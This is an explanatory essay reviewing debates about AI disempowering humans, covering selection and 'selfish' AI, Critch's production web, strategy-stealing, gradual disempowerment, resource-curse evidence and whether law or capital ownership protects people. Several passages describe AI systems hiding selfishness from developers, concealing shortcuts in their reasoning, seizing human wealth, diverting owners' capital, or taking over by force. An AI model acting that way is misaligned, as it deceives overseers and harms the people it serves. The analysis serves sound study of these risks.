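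In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the definition but deny that they will therefore be selfish. Dogs meet it too, but people have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, and dogs that attack people are often killed or kept from breeding. Selection among these dogs has therefore favoured the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think the crucial question is who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which models to build, copy and release, AI systems resemble domestic animals, and developers will try to weed out any that deceive them or seek power. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers borrow ideas from unrelated systems and can redesign a whole system at once.

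Boudry and Friederich think AI bred by humans could still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and an army could do much the same with AI weapons. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry finds a similar distinction in a newer paper on evolving AI. According to that paper, such systems might become dangerous long before they matched human intelligence.

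Boudry and Friederich quote a passage from Darwin that points to a weakness in their analogy between AI development and animal breeding. Darwin wrote that people can select only for traits they can see, while nature acts on every internal organ. AI developers face the same limit, so if they reward apparent obedience, they may get systems that are good at appearing obedient. When Google put pressure on a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts less and took more of them.

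Boudry and Friederich discuss a similar case, in which an AI system works out what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They reply that this argument is circular, because it assumes the system is already selfish. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, who relies on selection to explain the selfishness. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because ordinary training might produce a selfish system by accident, and selection based on appearances could then preserve it.

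Boudry and Friederich's claim that people fully control AI reproduction is becoming less secure. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 on its own. But Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads about a quarter of the research behind its successors, though people still supervise it. Boudry and Friederich argue that even an AI system that designed its own successors would be selecting with foresight, so its evolution would not be blind. But selection with foresight serves the purposes of whoever does the selecting, which in that case would be an AI system.

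### Where would a loyal firm turn against its owners?

Paul Christiano raised the most serious objection to the production web in the comments on Critch's post. Another AI researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, had already pointed out that the management assistants in the story don't do what their owners want, which is ordinary misalignment. Christiano asked why any firm would aim to maximise production if its AI was loyal to its shareholders. Such a firm could automate just as fully, trade with the same automated partners and produce just as cheaply, and its shareholders would still receive the profits.

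Competition explains why these firms produce so much, but not who gets the proceeds. At some point in the story, the shareholders stop benefiting, and Christiano asked which decision causes this and why a loyal automated chief executive would make it. If food or oxygen ran short, such a system would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity for its factories. If the whole economy was heading for disaster, it would explain the problem to the board.

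Critch replied that the board would gradually give up those conversations. At first the directors meet the automated chief executive regularly and correct any decisions they don't want. Then they notice that the meetings slow the company down, so they tell it to consult them less. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because rival companies are doing the same. Every board would like all boards to slow down, but they can't reach an agreement, partly because of competition law.

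Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. By this reasoning, an AI system that preserves 99.99% of what people care about in each decision could preserve almost none of it after a million decisions. But the calculation assumes that errors build up uncorrected. If a company's directors can ask what it has been doing, get an honest answer and take back control, they could prevent most of the damage.

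Christiano's central examples of misalignment include a system that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting further from what the owner really wants, and one that takes someone's property and won't return it on request. By his standard, Critch's automated chief executive is misaligned even though it never disobeys an order. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether better alignment or better agreements between firms would do more to prevent the disaster.

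Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought competition was the main reason anyone would give a badly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. But he found it hard to see how Critch's stories could happen without an extreme alignment failure, because honest AI advisers would tell governments and company leaders that they were about to die. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he called similar in many ways to Critch's. A reviewer who compared the two stories thought neither would be very plausible if people fixed either the alignment failure or the coordination failure.

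The economists have a strong point here. Competition can explain why firms remove people from decisions, but not why owners would lose what the firms earn. Critch tried to explain this by suggesting that the parts of rival societies most devoted to production would cooperate with one another and eventually overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose business, he said, so competition would discourage that kind of cooperation.

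### How much caring about people costs

Critch also worried that firms that aimed only to acquire more resources would outgrow firms that spent some of theirs on things people value. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99% of their income, and an owner who wants to spend something on human welfare reinvests 95%. He estimated that the second owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is smaller, a little under a third.

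At 3% annual growth, the economy would take about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold. In the economy Hanson forecasts, which doubles every three months, it would take just over three years. After that growth, people would still keep about two thirds of their original share and own far more in absolute terms.

The result changes if human control slows a firm down as well as costing it money. If a firm waits for human decisions and therefore grows at half its rivals' rate, it would grow only 100-fold while they grew 10,000-fold, so it would shrink by 99% relative to them. Christiano's calculation covers the cost of supporting people, which could be tiny in a rich economy, whereas Critch's story depends mainly on the delay from consulting them. People can avoid that delay only if they can safely let AI systems act for long periods without asking, so much depends on whether those systems are loyal.

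### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano had explained the idea behind his objection in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning people can decide later what to do with it.

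For example, an AI system that wants to make paperclips and a person who wants a good life for their children could both start by building the same profitable factory. They would behave differently only when they spent the profits. This assumption sets the growth gap in the selection model above to zero, so misaligned systems that began with 10% of the world's resources would end up with about 10% of its influence.

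Christiano uses the strategy-stealing assumption as a premise for other arguments, and he also wants researchers to help make it true. It fails if loyal AI systems are less capable than disloyal ones, which could happen if making a system safe means making it cautious or having it wait for human approval. It also fails if people can't coordinate as well as their AI rivals, or if laws and customs prevent them from using strategies their rivals can use. One critic reviewed the difficulties Christiano lists and concluded that the assumption was more or less completely false.

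Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, argued that people are safer with an AI system that respects their present wishes and accepts correction, but that such a system could lose to a rival that plans far ahead without consulting anyone. Deferring to people would put it at a disadvantage because they make mistakes, plan badly and fail to understand subtle strategies.

Christiano answered that he had broad wishes in mind, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An AI system could follow that instruction in ways its owner would never have thought of. Dai replied that Christiano's earlier examples had been much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, and suspected him of using narrow wishes to argue for safety and broad ones to argue for competitiveness. Christiano said the narrow examples described a stage of training. The finished system would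 follow what its owner would want after careful thought, and would know as much as its rivals about which resources were worth having.

An owner who gives an AI system broad instructions can't check each step, and has to trust that the system has correctly judged what they would want after more thought. Giving narrower instructions lets the owner check more, but they fall behind competitors. People can have both safety and speed only if alignment works well enough for them to stop checking, so the objection to Critch depends heavily on solving alignment.

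Christiano also accepted that people might make poor choices. Some could hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and others might care little about the distant future. Loyal AI systems would not prevent such losses, because they would be doing what their owners asked.

### Whether good values can compete

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the question more generally in a July 2025 talk, which began by distinguishing work from the values that direct it. For example, when parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith expects machines to eventually outcompete people at almost every kind of work, but human values might still do well if capable machines served them.

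Carlsmith then distinguished two ways in which competition can destroy what people value. The first is the kind seen in an arms race, where every country may spend more than it would like and all would be better off with an agreement. Critch's boards are in the same position, since each would rather keep its meetings if the others did too. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because everyone involved has a reason to want a solution and better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

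Agreements to stop racing don't help against a rival that values the race itself. Carlsmith imagines beings that value only growth and consumption, which he compares to locusts. They might burn the resources of an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximiser would rather agree to stop, because it wants the resources for paperclips, but the locusts want to keep consuming and expanding. Strategy-stealing fails here because anyone who copied the locusts would destroy what they were competing for.

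More ordinary disadvantages could have a similar effect. People who refuse to lie or exploit others may lose to rivals who are willing to. People also have fragile bodies to protect. In the production web scenario, firms could let the air become unbreathable without harming their machines, while people would have to pay to keep it clean. People may also spend more than their rivals on making sure that their successors keep the same values.

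Carlsmith isn't sure that a world shaped by unlimited competition would be worthless. Its inhabitants would need to be intelligent enough to build spacecraft, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence. He still thinks such a world could plausibly be so bad that people shouldn't risk it. One commenter on the talk estimated that doing nothing about locust-like rivals would lose about 20% of the future's value on average.

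Preventing this kind of competition has its own dangers. Someone would need the power to stop certain values or systems from spreading, perhaps forever, and that power could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Carlsmith favours some limits despite these risks. This conclusion is awkward for a distributed transition, which the economists find reassuring because no single power dominates it.

### Efficiency and independence

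Christiano's argument assumes that people who own loyal firms are secure. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that economists tend to overlook the autonomy people give up for efficiency. By autonomy he means roughly the ability of individuals, families, communities and nations to survive and carry out their plans even when others are hostile. He argues that economists usually ask what pays best in present conditions, but political power depends on what would happen in the worst case.

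Free trade is one of his examples. American companies saved money by moving manufacturing abroad, and now even most US military supply chains depend on Chinese production. The savings lowered prices and raised profits straight away, while the full harm from this dependence would appear only in a crisis or a war.

The production web could create the same kind of dependence. A town that buys its food from automated farms at half the old price is better off every year the farms deliver. Once the last local farmers have retired and sold their land, the town has to accept whatever terms the automated farms offer. This does no harm if the firms that run them are loyal, but the town has no protection if they aren't. It gave up that protection through purchases that each made sense.

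Ngo's discussion of land taxes shows how market pressure can reach people who would rather not compete. A community that provides for itself has little income, so it pays little income tax. But under a land value tax, its community hall would owe as much as a business on the same site, so the community might have to make more money from the hall or close it. Rising rents in an automated economy would put similar pressure on anyone who doesn't own their land.

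Ngo names Hanson, Christiano and Shulman among the influential people who apply economic ideas to AI, but mostly leaves readers to work out what is wrong with those ideas. He also admits that forecasters who think this way correctly predicted AI's spread through society and the huge investment in it. He suggests that economics may predict well while institutions are stable, but politics may matter more over longer periods, especially once AI systems can hold political power. Commenters replied that economists already study credible threats and long-term cooperation, and that a country can subsidise the industries it needs without giving up free trade.

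*Liberalism Forever* (2026) comes close to the opposite view. It argues that people who worry about the far future sometimes give too little weight to tools from economics, political science and law, and that using these tools tends to make bad futures look less likely. But it also says that liberal institutions will have to change, perhaps radically, to bring AI systems into the economic and political order. The regulators in Critch's scenario fail partly because they don't make such changes. They keep relying on bank records and consumer prices to monitor firms that no longer use banks and have made nearly everything cheap.

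## What institutions do when they need people less

Hanson expects law and politics to keep AI ventures under control, which assumes that governments will keep serving their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments do so largely because they need people's work, and that AI could remove that need. People could then lose control even if every AI followed its instructions and none sought power.

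### Explicit and implicit control

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned explicitly by voting, striking and boycotting companies. They also do so implicitly by supplying the work and thought that economies, states and cultures depend on, since an institution that ruins the people it depends on eventually fails. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

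The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way through explicit choices, and through the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
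5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the rest. A rich company can use its money to change the law, for example, and the new law can make it richer.
6. If the systems fail together, people are likely to end up disempowered, perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim. People lose implicit influence when nobody needs their work, but it is less obvious why their votes should count for less. One reason is that people can enforce their rights partly because the state needs their cooperation. A government that cancelled an election today would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers refusing to deploy. It would risk much less if machines did the work, produced the taxable profits and guarded the streets.

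Rich democracies need little work from retired people, who still vote and draw pensions. This apparent counterexample comes from societies with many workers, who have parents, expect to grow old themselves, and could make trouble for a government that broke its promises to retired people. No country has tried to keep such promises when almost nobody worked.

### What a state gets from its people

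Most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens, so they gain when citizens are productive. Suppose a child's schooling costs the government $150,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $600,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government collects an extra $180,000, for a net gain of $30,000. If competition from AI cuts the increase in earnings by a third, the government collects only $120,000 and loses $30,000. A government that cared only about revenue would then stop funding the schooling, even though it would still raise the child's earnings by $400,000. Taxes on AI profits could replace the lost revenue, but they wouldn't give such a government a reason to fund the schooling again.

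Soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders. If it badly mistreats the population they come from, they may also overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Kulveit and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to weaken both restraints. They also expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they start.

Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of fifty people, any of whom can stop it, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The order would succeed about 0.5% of the time. If machines replaced 45 of the fifty, it would succeed 59% of the time. Real refusals are less independent than this, since people often wait to see what their colleagues do, and one refusal rarely stops an army. Even so, replacing people with machines would leave a ruler with fewer to persuade.

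Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI systems would be more consistent and cheaper. If the government could control them, they also wouldn't take bribes or build up their own power bases, so many governments would welcome them. But citizens can question a human official, whereas an AI system's decision may be too complicated to review without another AI's help. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become just as hard to understand.

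Even collecting taxes and keeping order depend mostly on people complying voluntarily. Surveillance makes it easier to force people to comply, so a government with enough surveillance could govern with less consent.

Many of these changes would be popular. Kulveit and colleagues expect that an automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Competition between countries would also push governments to automate, since a country that kept people in charge of defence or economic planning might fall behind.

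Paying people an income from taxes on AI would partly offset the fall in labour's share of income, but it would also change who depends on whom. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation, but if they relied on its payments instead, it could threaten to stop paying them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would rely on the state to fix the economy just as their influence over the state was weakening.

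David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, adds a more direct reason for governments to restrict freedom. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that countries can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do, he expects governments would have to crack down to survive. They would also have less reason to let people move about freely, because fewer people would need to get to work. His prediction seems too confident, since plenty of people without jobs have never taken up politics, but a much smaller number of full-time activists could frighten a government.

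### Why states gave people rights

Kulveit and colleagues base their view of history partly on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states developed more inclusive institutions because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. On this account, competition between economies gave governments a reason to build schools, and the need for motivated mass armies gave them a reason to extend political rights. Duvenaud likewise told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that democracy came from competition between nations rather than from moral enlightenment.

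*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an older example from research on how competition shapes states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and power was concentrated in that elite. Iron later made it possible to equip large armies of foot soldiers. Power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

Drago and Laine list two explanations besides incentives for why states came to treat people better: the liberal ideas of the Enlightenment, and growing wealth, which let governments help the poor without going bankrupt. They expect AI to increase wealth and to affect ideas in complicated ways, but they think incentives matter most over the long run.

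The link between taxes and rights is also disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross notes in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that scholars have traced demands for representation in early modern England and France to rulers' attempts to raise taxes. But he quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found little evidence of this in that region. Heavy taxes there led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy.

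The history of rich democracies can't easily settle the matter, because their governments came to need educated workers and mass armies over roughly the same centuries in which the countries grew rich and liberal ideas spread. A better test would be a state that became rich without needing most of its people, and some oil producers come close to that.

### What oil does to democracy

A rentier state is a country whose government relies largely on payments from abroad, such as oil revenue, that few of its citizens help to earn. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, rentier states should be less democratic than other countries with similar incomes.

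Ross tested this with data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and checked whether oil exports as a share of GDP predicted the score five years later. He allowed for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and changes that affected all countries in a given year.

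Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A country as reliant on them as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower on democracy because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and farm exports did not. This fits the theory well, because farming employs many more people and sends less money straight to the government. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Ross controlled for differences between regions such as the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

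Oil did less harm to democracy in richer countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if its income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. He saw no such harm from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Countries with oil may also differ from those without it in ways that no list of controls captures. Researchers can reduce this problem with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that when he added them, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

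Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their challenge on this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They collected data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They also looked separately at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that in 45, resources had either helped democracy or made no difference.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and objected to both conclusions. Most of the 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had progressed much more. The long history was also misleading, because before 1918 no country produced even $100 of oil per person a year. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, in a wave that peaked between 1973 and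 1976.

The effect appears only after this change, as we would expect if government revenue is what matters. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers (countries with at least $100 of oil per person a year) became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if the threshold is raised to $500. The result held when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own past.

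However, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of political freedom. In Latin America the pattern may even be reversed. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

The timing is the best evidence for a resource curse, because it is hard to see why a hidden difference between countries would start to matter only when governments began collecting the resource revenue. But the strongest results are about dictatorships that survived, so they are weaker evidence about whether an established democracy would collapse if it no longer needed its citizens' taxes.

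Norway is the best-known reason for hope. About 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, and Drago and Laine put its national investment fund at more than $300,000 per citizen, yet it is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. But when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with strong democracies avoided the harm. This evidence suggests that the effect on democracy depends heavily on the state of a country's institutions when the money arrives.

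### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine expect that if governments and companies can get their income from AI instead of from people, they would by default stop investing in citizens and employees, because doing so would no longer be profitable. They call this the "intelligence curse". Companies would have no reason to compete for staff with high salaries and free meals, and governments would have much less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine suggest that one warning sign would be a large rise, driven by AI companies, in the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022 that share was 11.5% for the average OECD government.

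Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently resource-rich states can treat their people. Each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money.

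Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by the threats rulers face. A ruler who fears a revolt has reason to spend money on the population. This supports the idea that people do well when they have something to bargain with. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help for long against a government with advanced AI, which could detect rebels early and fight them with drones.

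They expect AI to be worse for people than oil for two further reasons. Oil eventually runs out, so a sensible ruler tries to develop other industries, which need workers. AI keeps improving, so it gives a ruler less reason to do this. An oil state also needs soldiers, officials and people to run the ports, while AI and robots could eventually do all these jobs. The oil studies therefore provide a lot of evidence about what happens when a government no longer needs its people's taxes, but very little about what happens when it doesn't need them as soldiers either.

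In other respects the comparison with oil may be too pessimistic. A rentier state sells its oil to foreigners, and the money goes straight to the government. The leading AI companies are private and sell to businesses and consumers at home, so a government would have to tax them to get the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil had little effect on democracy while private companies kept most of the profits. But those companies were foreign, whereas an AI company that paid a large share of its own government's budget could demand political influence in return, much as taxpayers once did.

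AI could also make looking after people very cheap. If the economy grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would cost about 1% of output. A selfish government might well pay this to avoid trouble. Ross's finding that oil does less harm in richer countries is consistent with this. But governments can't be relied on to pay, since Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have afforded to save many more children than they did.

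### Few people in charge, or none

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that states may stop serving citizens whose work they don't need, but he doubts that this would leave all humans without power. He thinks the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. He guesses that humanity is about ten times less likely to lose all control despite solving the alignment problem than to suffer either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

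Davidson asks how the people at the top would lose control. He expects a few countries and AI companies to dominate, led by perhaps a few dozen people. If alignment has been solved, honest AI advisers would warn them, as Shulman argued about Critch's stories. None of them wants to lose everything, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, each can punish the others for breaking an agreement. Davidson also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. He thinks refusing might be a serious mistake.

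He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Developers would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Nearly aligned systems would help solve it, and any that secretly sabotaged the work would be the power-seeking kind that researchers already worry about. But he allows that slight misalignment might last if people's real interests turned out to be very hard to specify.

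Unlike a coup, the concentration of power that Davidson describes doesn't require anyone to break the law or even plan to take over. Company owners and officials could let markets and elections run while other people's work, money and influence lost their value. Davidson considers coups more worrying because they would put power in even fewer hands. For most people the difference might not matter much, because either way they would depend on the goodwill of whoever remained in charge and could do little if they lost it.

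Even if rival powers check one another, as optimists hope, this may not help ordinary people. A few hundred owners and officials could restrain one another effectively and still agree to ignore everyone else. Nearly everyone would then have lost control, although humanity would not have lost it in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues mean, since some humans would still have it.

Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, he agrees with Davidson. But if it means that a system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wishes reasonably well, he thinks people could still lose control. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution, and he regards the person nominally in charge as more its servant than its master.

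Kulveit gives the US government as an example. If its AI systems are loyal to the state as a whole, the systems may run it well while the president and other officials approve decisions they no longer shape, leaving nobody really in charge. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the government would resist.

Davidson asked what would make the systems loyal to the state rather than to the people who run it, and why those people wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's example doesn't fully answer these questions. A constitution divides power among many people so that none of them can easily redirect the government. AI systems built to respect those limits would resist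 a president who wanted to misuse them, but they might also resist a president trying to restore human control. To prevent misuse and still be able to restore control, people would need a lawful way to change the systems' goals, and enough understanding to use it.

Another of the paper's authors questioned whether leaders would want to keep control forever. Some might agree to let their AI do as it pleased after a hundred years if they could be rich and powerful until then. Anyone who refused such deals could lose ground to those who accepted them. The author added that even leaders who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson finds it hard to see why people with loyal AI advisers couldn't take back control later.

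Even if Davidson is right that a catastrophe would require misalignment, people's economic importance affects how much harm misalignment would do. One commenter argued that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if economies still needed people. Another replied that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, and thought this was because the governments needed them. A slightly misaligned AI government that didn't need its citizens might have nothing to stop it from doing so.

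### How kings lost power

Both Duvenaud and Kulveit use kings to show that someone can keep a title and lose the power that once came with it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. According to Kulveit, it descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Early on, the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. Today he has almost no say. The Institute for Government's *Future challenges for the monarchy* (2023) explains that Parliament even makes the laws that govern the succession and the monarchy's funding.

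One of Davidson's readers objected that the British monarchy's loss of power was nothing like a gradual, peaceful loss of control. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied it and lost his throne to a rival who accepted much weaker powers. After revolutions in America and France, later British kings gave up most of their remaining powers when Parliament asked, because they could see what might happen if they refused. On this reading, the closest parallel would be AI systems that seize some countries by force and then persuade the rest to surrender.

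The same reader thought persuasion played a part too, though a smaller one. Most of the best writers were commoners, and kings and nobles who read them sometimes came to believe ordinary people should have more power. A different commenter pointed out that medieval kings had never been as powerful as they claimed. Nobles put up with a king because his court settled their disputes, and they removed kings who became too unpopular. When later kings began to take the absolute power kings had always claimed, they weakened the nobles' reason for having a king.

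The violence counts against using kings as an example of power that slips away without anyone trying to take it. Parliament wanted Charles I's powers, and it had to fight a war to get them because he could raise his own army. A president or the head of an AI company might also be able to resist, which supports Davidson's view that people at the top would not lose control quietly. Citizens would find it much harder to resist if they no longer had jobs to walk out of or relatives in the army.

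## Whether owning capital keeps people in control

People without jobs cannot strike, but they may still have money. If machines generate most of the world's income and people own the machines, the income still goes to people. This is probably the best reassurance economists offer about a world without wages, because pensioners already live on rents, dividends and interest. They buy what they need from younger people who could easily overpower them.

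### Retiring among robots

Robin Hanson made this argument in two older blog posts. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another to retire in. They would want low prices and protection from theft and violence, and wouldn't look for a place where the people were weak or stupid, or consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should judge a future full of far more capable robots in the same way. If the robots keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable place in that world, though not a central one.

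His second post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that people couldn't expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful AI that was merely neutral about human existence. Hanson accepts that war or theft could take what people own, and that richer neighbours could outbid them for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. When cars arrived, he notes, most horses could no longer earn their keep, but horses had no savings. Hanson thinks modest savings today and secure property rights later could support many descendants.

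Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made a similar case when Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on a discussion forum in January 2025. He argued that people in an AI economy could live like retirees, trading their land, businesses and investments for what AI systems produce. He added that any one person is already helpless against everyone else combined, but the law protects people, so few live in fear of this. He also compared people to the aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who lost power as a class without necessarily becoming worse off.

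Another reader, Ian Turner, asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. They couldn't have, so Barnett's answer depends on AI systems having their own reasons to maintain laws that also cover people.

### Why AI systems might keep the law

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace suggested why law might protect a weak minority even if nobody else cares about them. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law, as she describes it, is a commitment by nearly everyone to side with whoever is being robbed. Someone who wants to rob a weak minority has to win over a majority of the powerful, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so the robbers have to worry about being robbed next.

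The precedent set by seizing people's wealth could deter AI systems even if it exposed them to only a small risk. Suppose people own a share s of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems seize people's share and divide it in proportion to what they already have, each one's wealth grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). If the precedent then gives each a probability p of losing everything to a later coalition, joining the seizure raises a system's expected wealth only if p is less than s. When people own 5% of all wealth, a risk of just over 5% is enough to deter the AI systems. They have less to gain from a seizure as the human share falls, which slightly favours Hanson's view that people could live safely on a small share.

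But p could be close to zero. Grace warns that a clear division between humans and AI systems would make robbery much safer for the robbers, because everyone would know in advance which side to join and could treat the robbery as a one-off. She thinks people would be better off among a wide variety of robots and human-machine hybrids, and that separate laws for humans and AI systems would be a terrible idea. Hanson also recommends mixing the two groups and using the same institutions for both.

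Grace isn't sure how much of today's peace comes from law and how much from sympathy. She thinks criminals and hated minorities usually fare much better than they would without law, but says she hasn't studied this extensively. Many governments have stripped an unpopular group of its property, often by changing the law first. AI systems that are similar to each other might also be able to switch sides together more easily than people can.

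*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* accepts much of Hanson's point about law but argues that people would gain far more from AI systems that wanted them to be happy than from ones that merely traded with them. Hanson could agree and still prefer to rely on law, since he thinks nations already keep the peace mainly through commitments and monitoring.

### AI systems with savings

Laws shared by people and AI systems may have to let the AI systems own property. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people or escape. An AI system that owned property would also have a stake in property rights.

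However, AI systems that can own property can also save, and Hanson concedes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that they might come to hold most capital. This complicates his advice on law. Keeping AI systems out of the property system protects the human share of wealth, but it draws the line between people and AI systems that Grace warns about. Letting them in blurs that line, but people must then compete with systems that may save more and invest better.

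Tom Davidson doubts that AI systems would accumulate much wealth. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if they earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, he expects, as Hanson does, that competition would push their pay down to their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. Even if they earned more, governments could tax that income at over 50% and give the proceeds to people. He also sees no reason why competition would favour AI systems that own themselves, since loyal ones could compete just as well, as Christiano argued about the production web.

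A reader replied to Davidson that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. The same reader thought AI income would be as hard to tax as company profits, because an AI system could disguise its own consumption as a business expense. Davidson agreed that this could shift the economy towards what AI systems want, even if nobody paid them wages. An AI system that orders more computing power than its owner's business needs is taking the owner's capital, even if the accounts record the order as a business expense.

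### How factories overtook land

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gives the fullest argument that owning capital won't be enough to keep people in control in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most capital and controlled politics in almost every society. Industry needed huge investments, so the landowners should have been perfectly placed to own it. Within one or two centuries, they had lost most or all of their importance, often without violence.

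Millidge's first explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Factories earned far more than fields and could expand much faster, so industrialists who began with little soon overtook the landowners. AI may create new kinds of capital in the same way, so people who own most of today's assets could own little of the capital that is valuable later.

Millidge thinks that in a fast-changing economy, investors can't avoid this by buying a small piece of everything, as an index fund does, because most of the growth goes to new firms that aren't in any index yet. Many of these firms need little outside money. An industrialist could start with a loan for one factory and use its profits to build the next, so the wealthy never got a chance to buy in.

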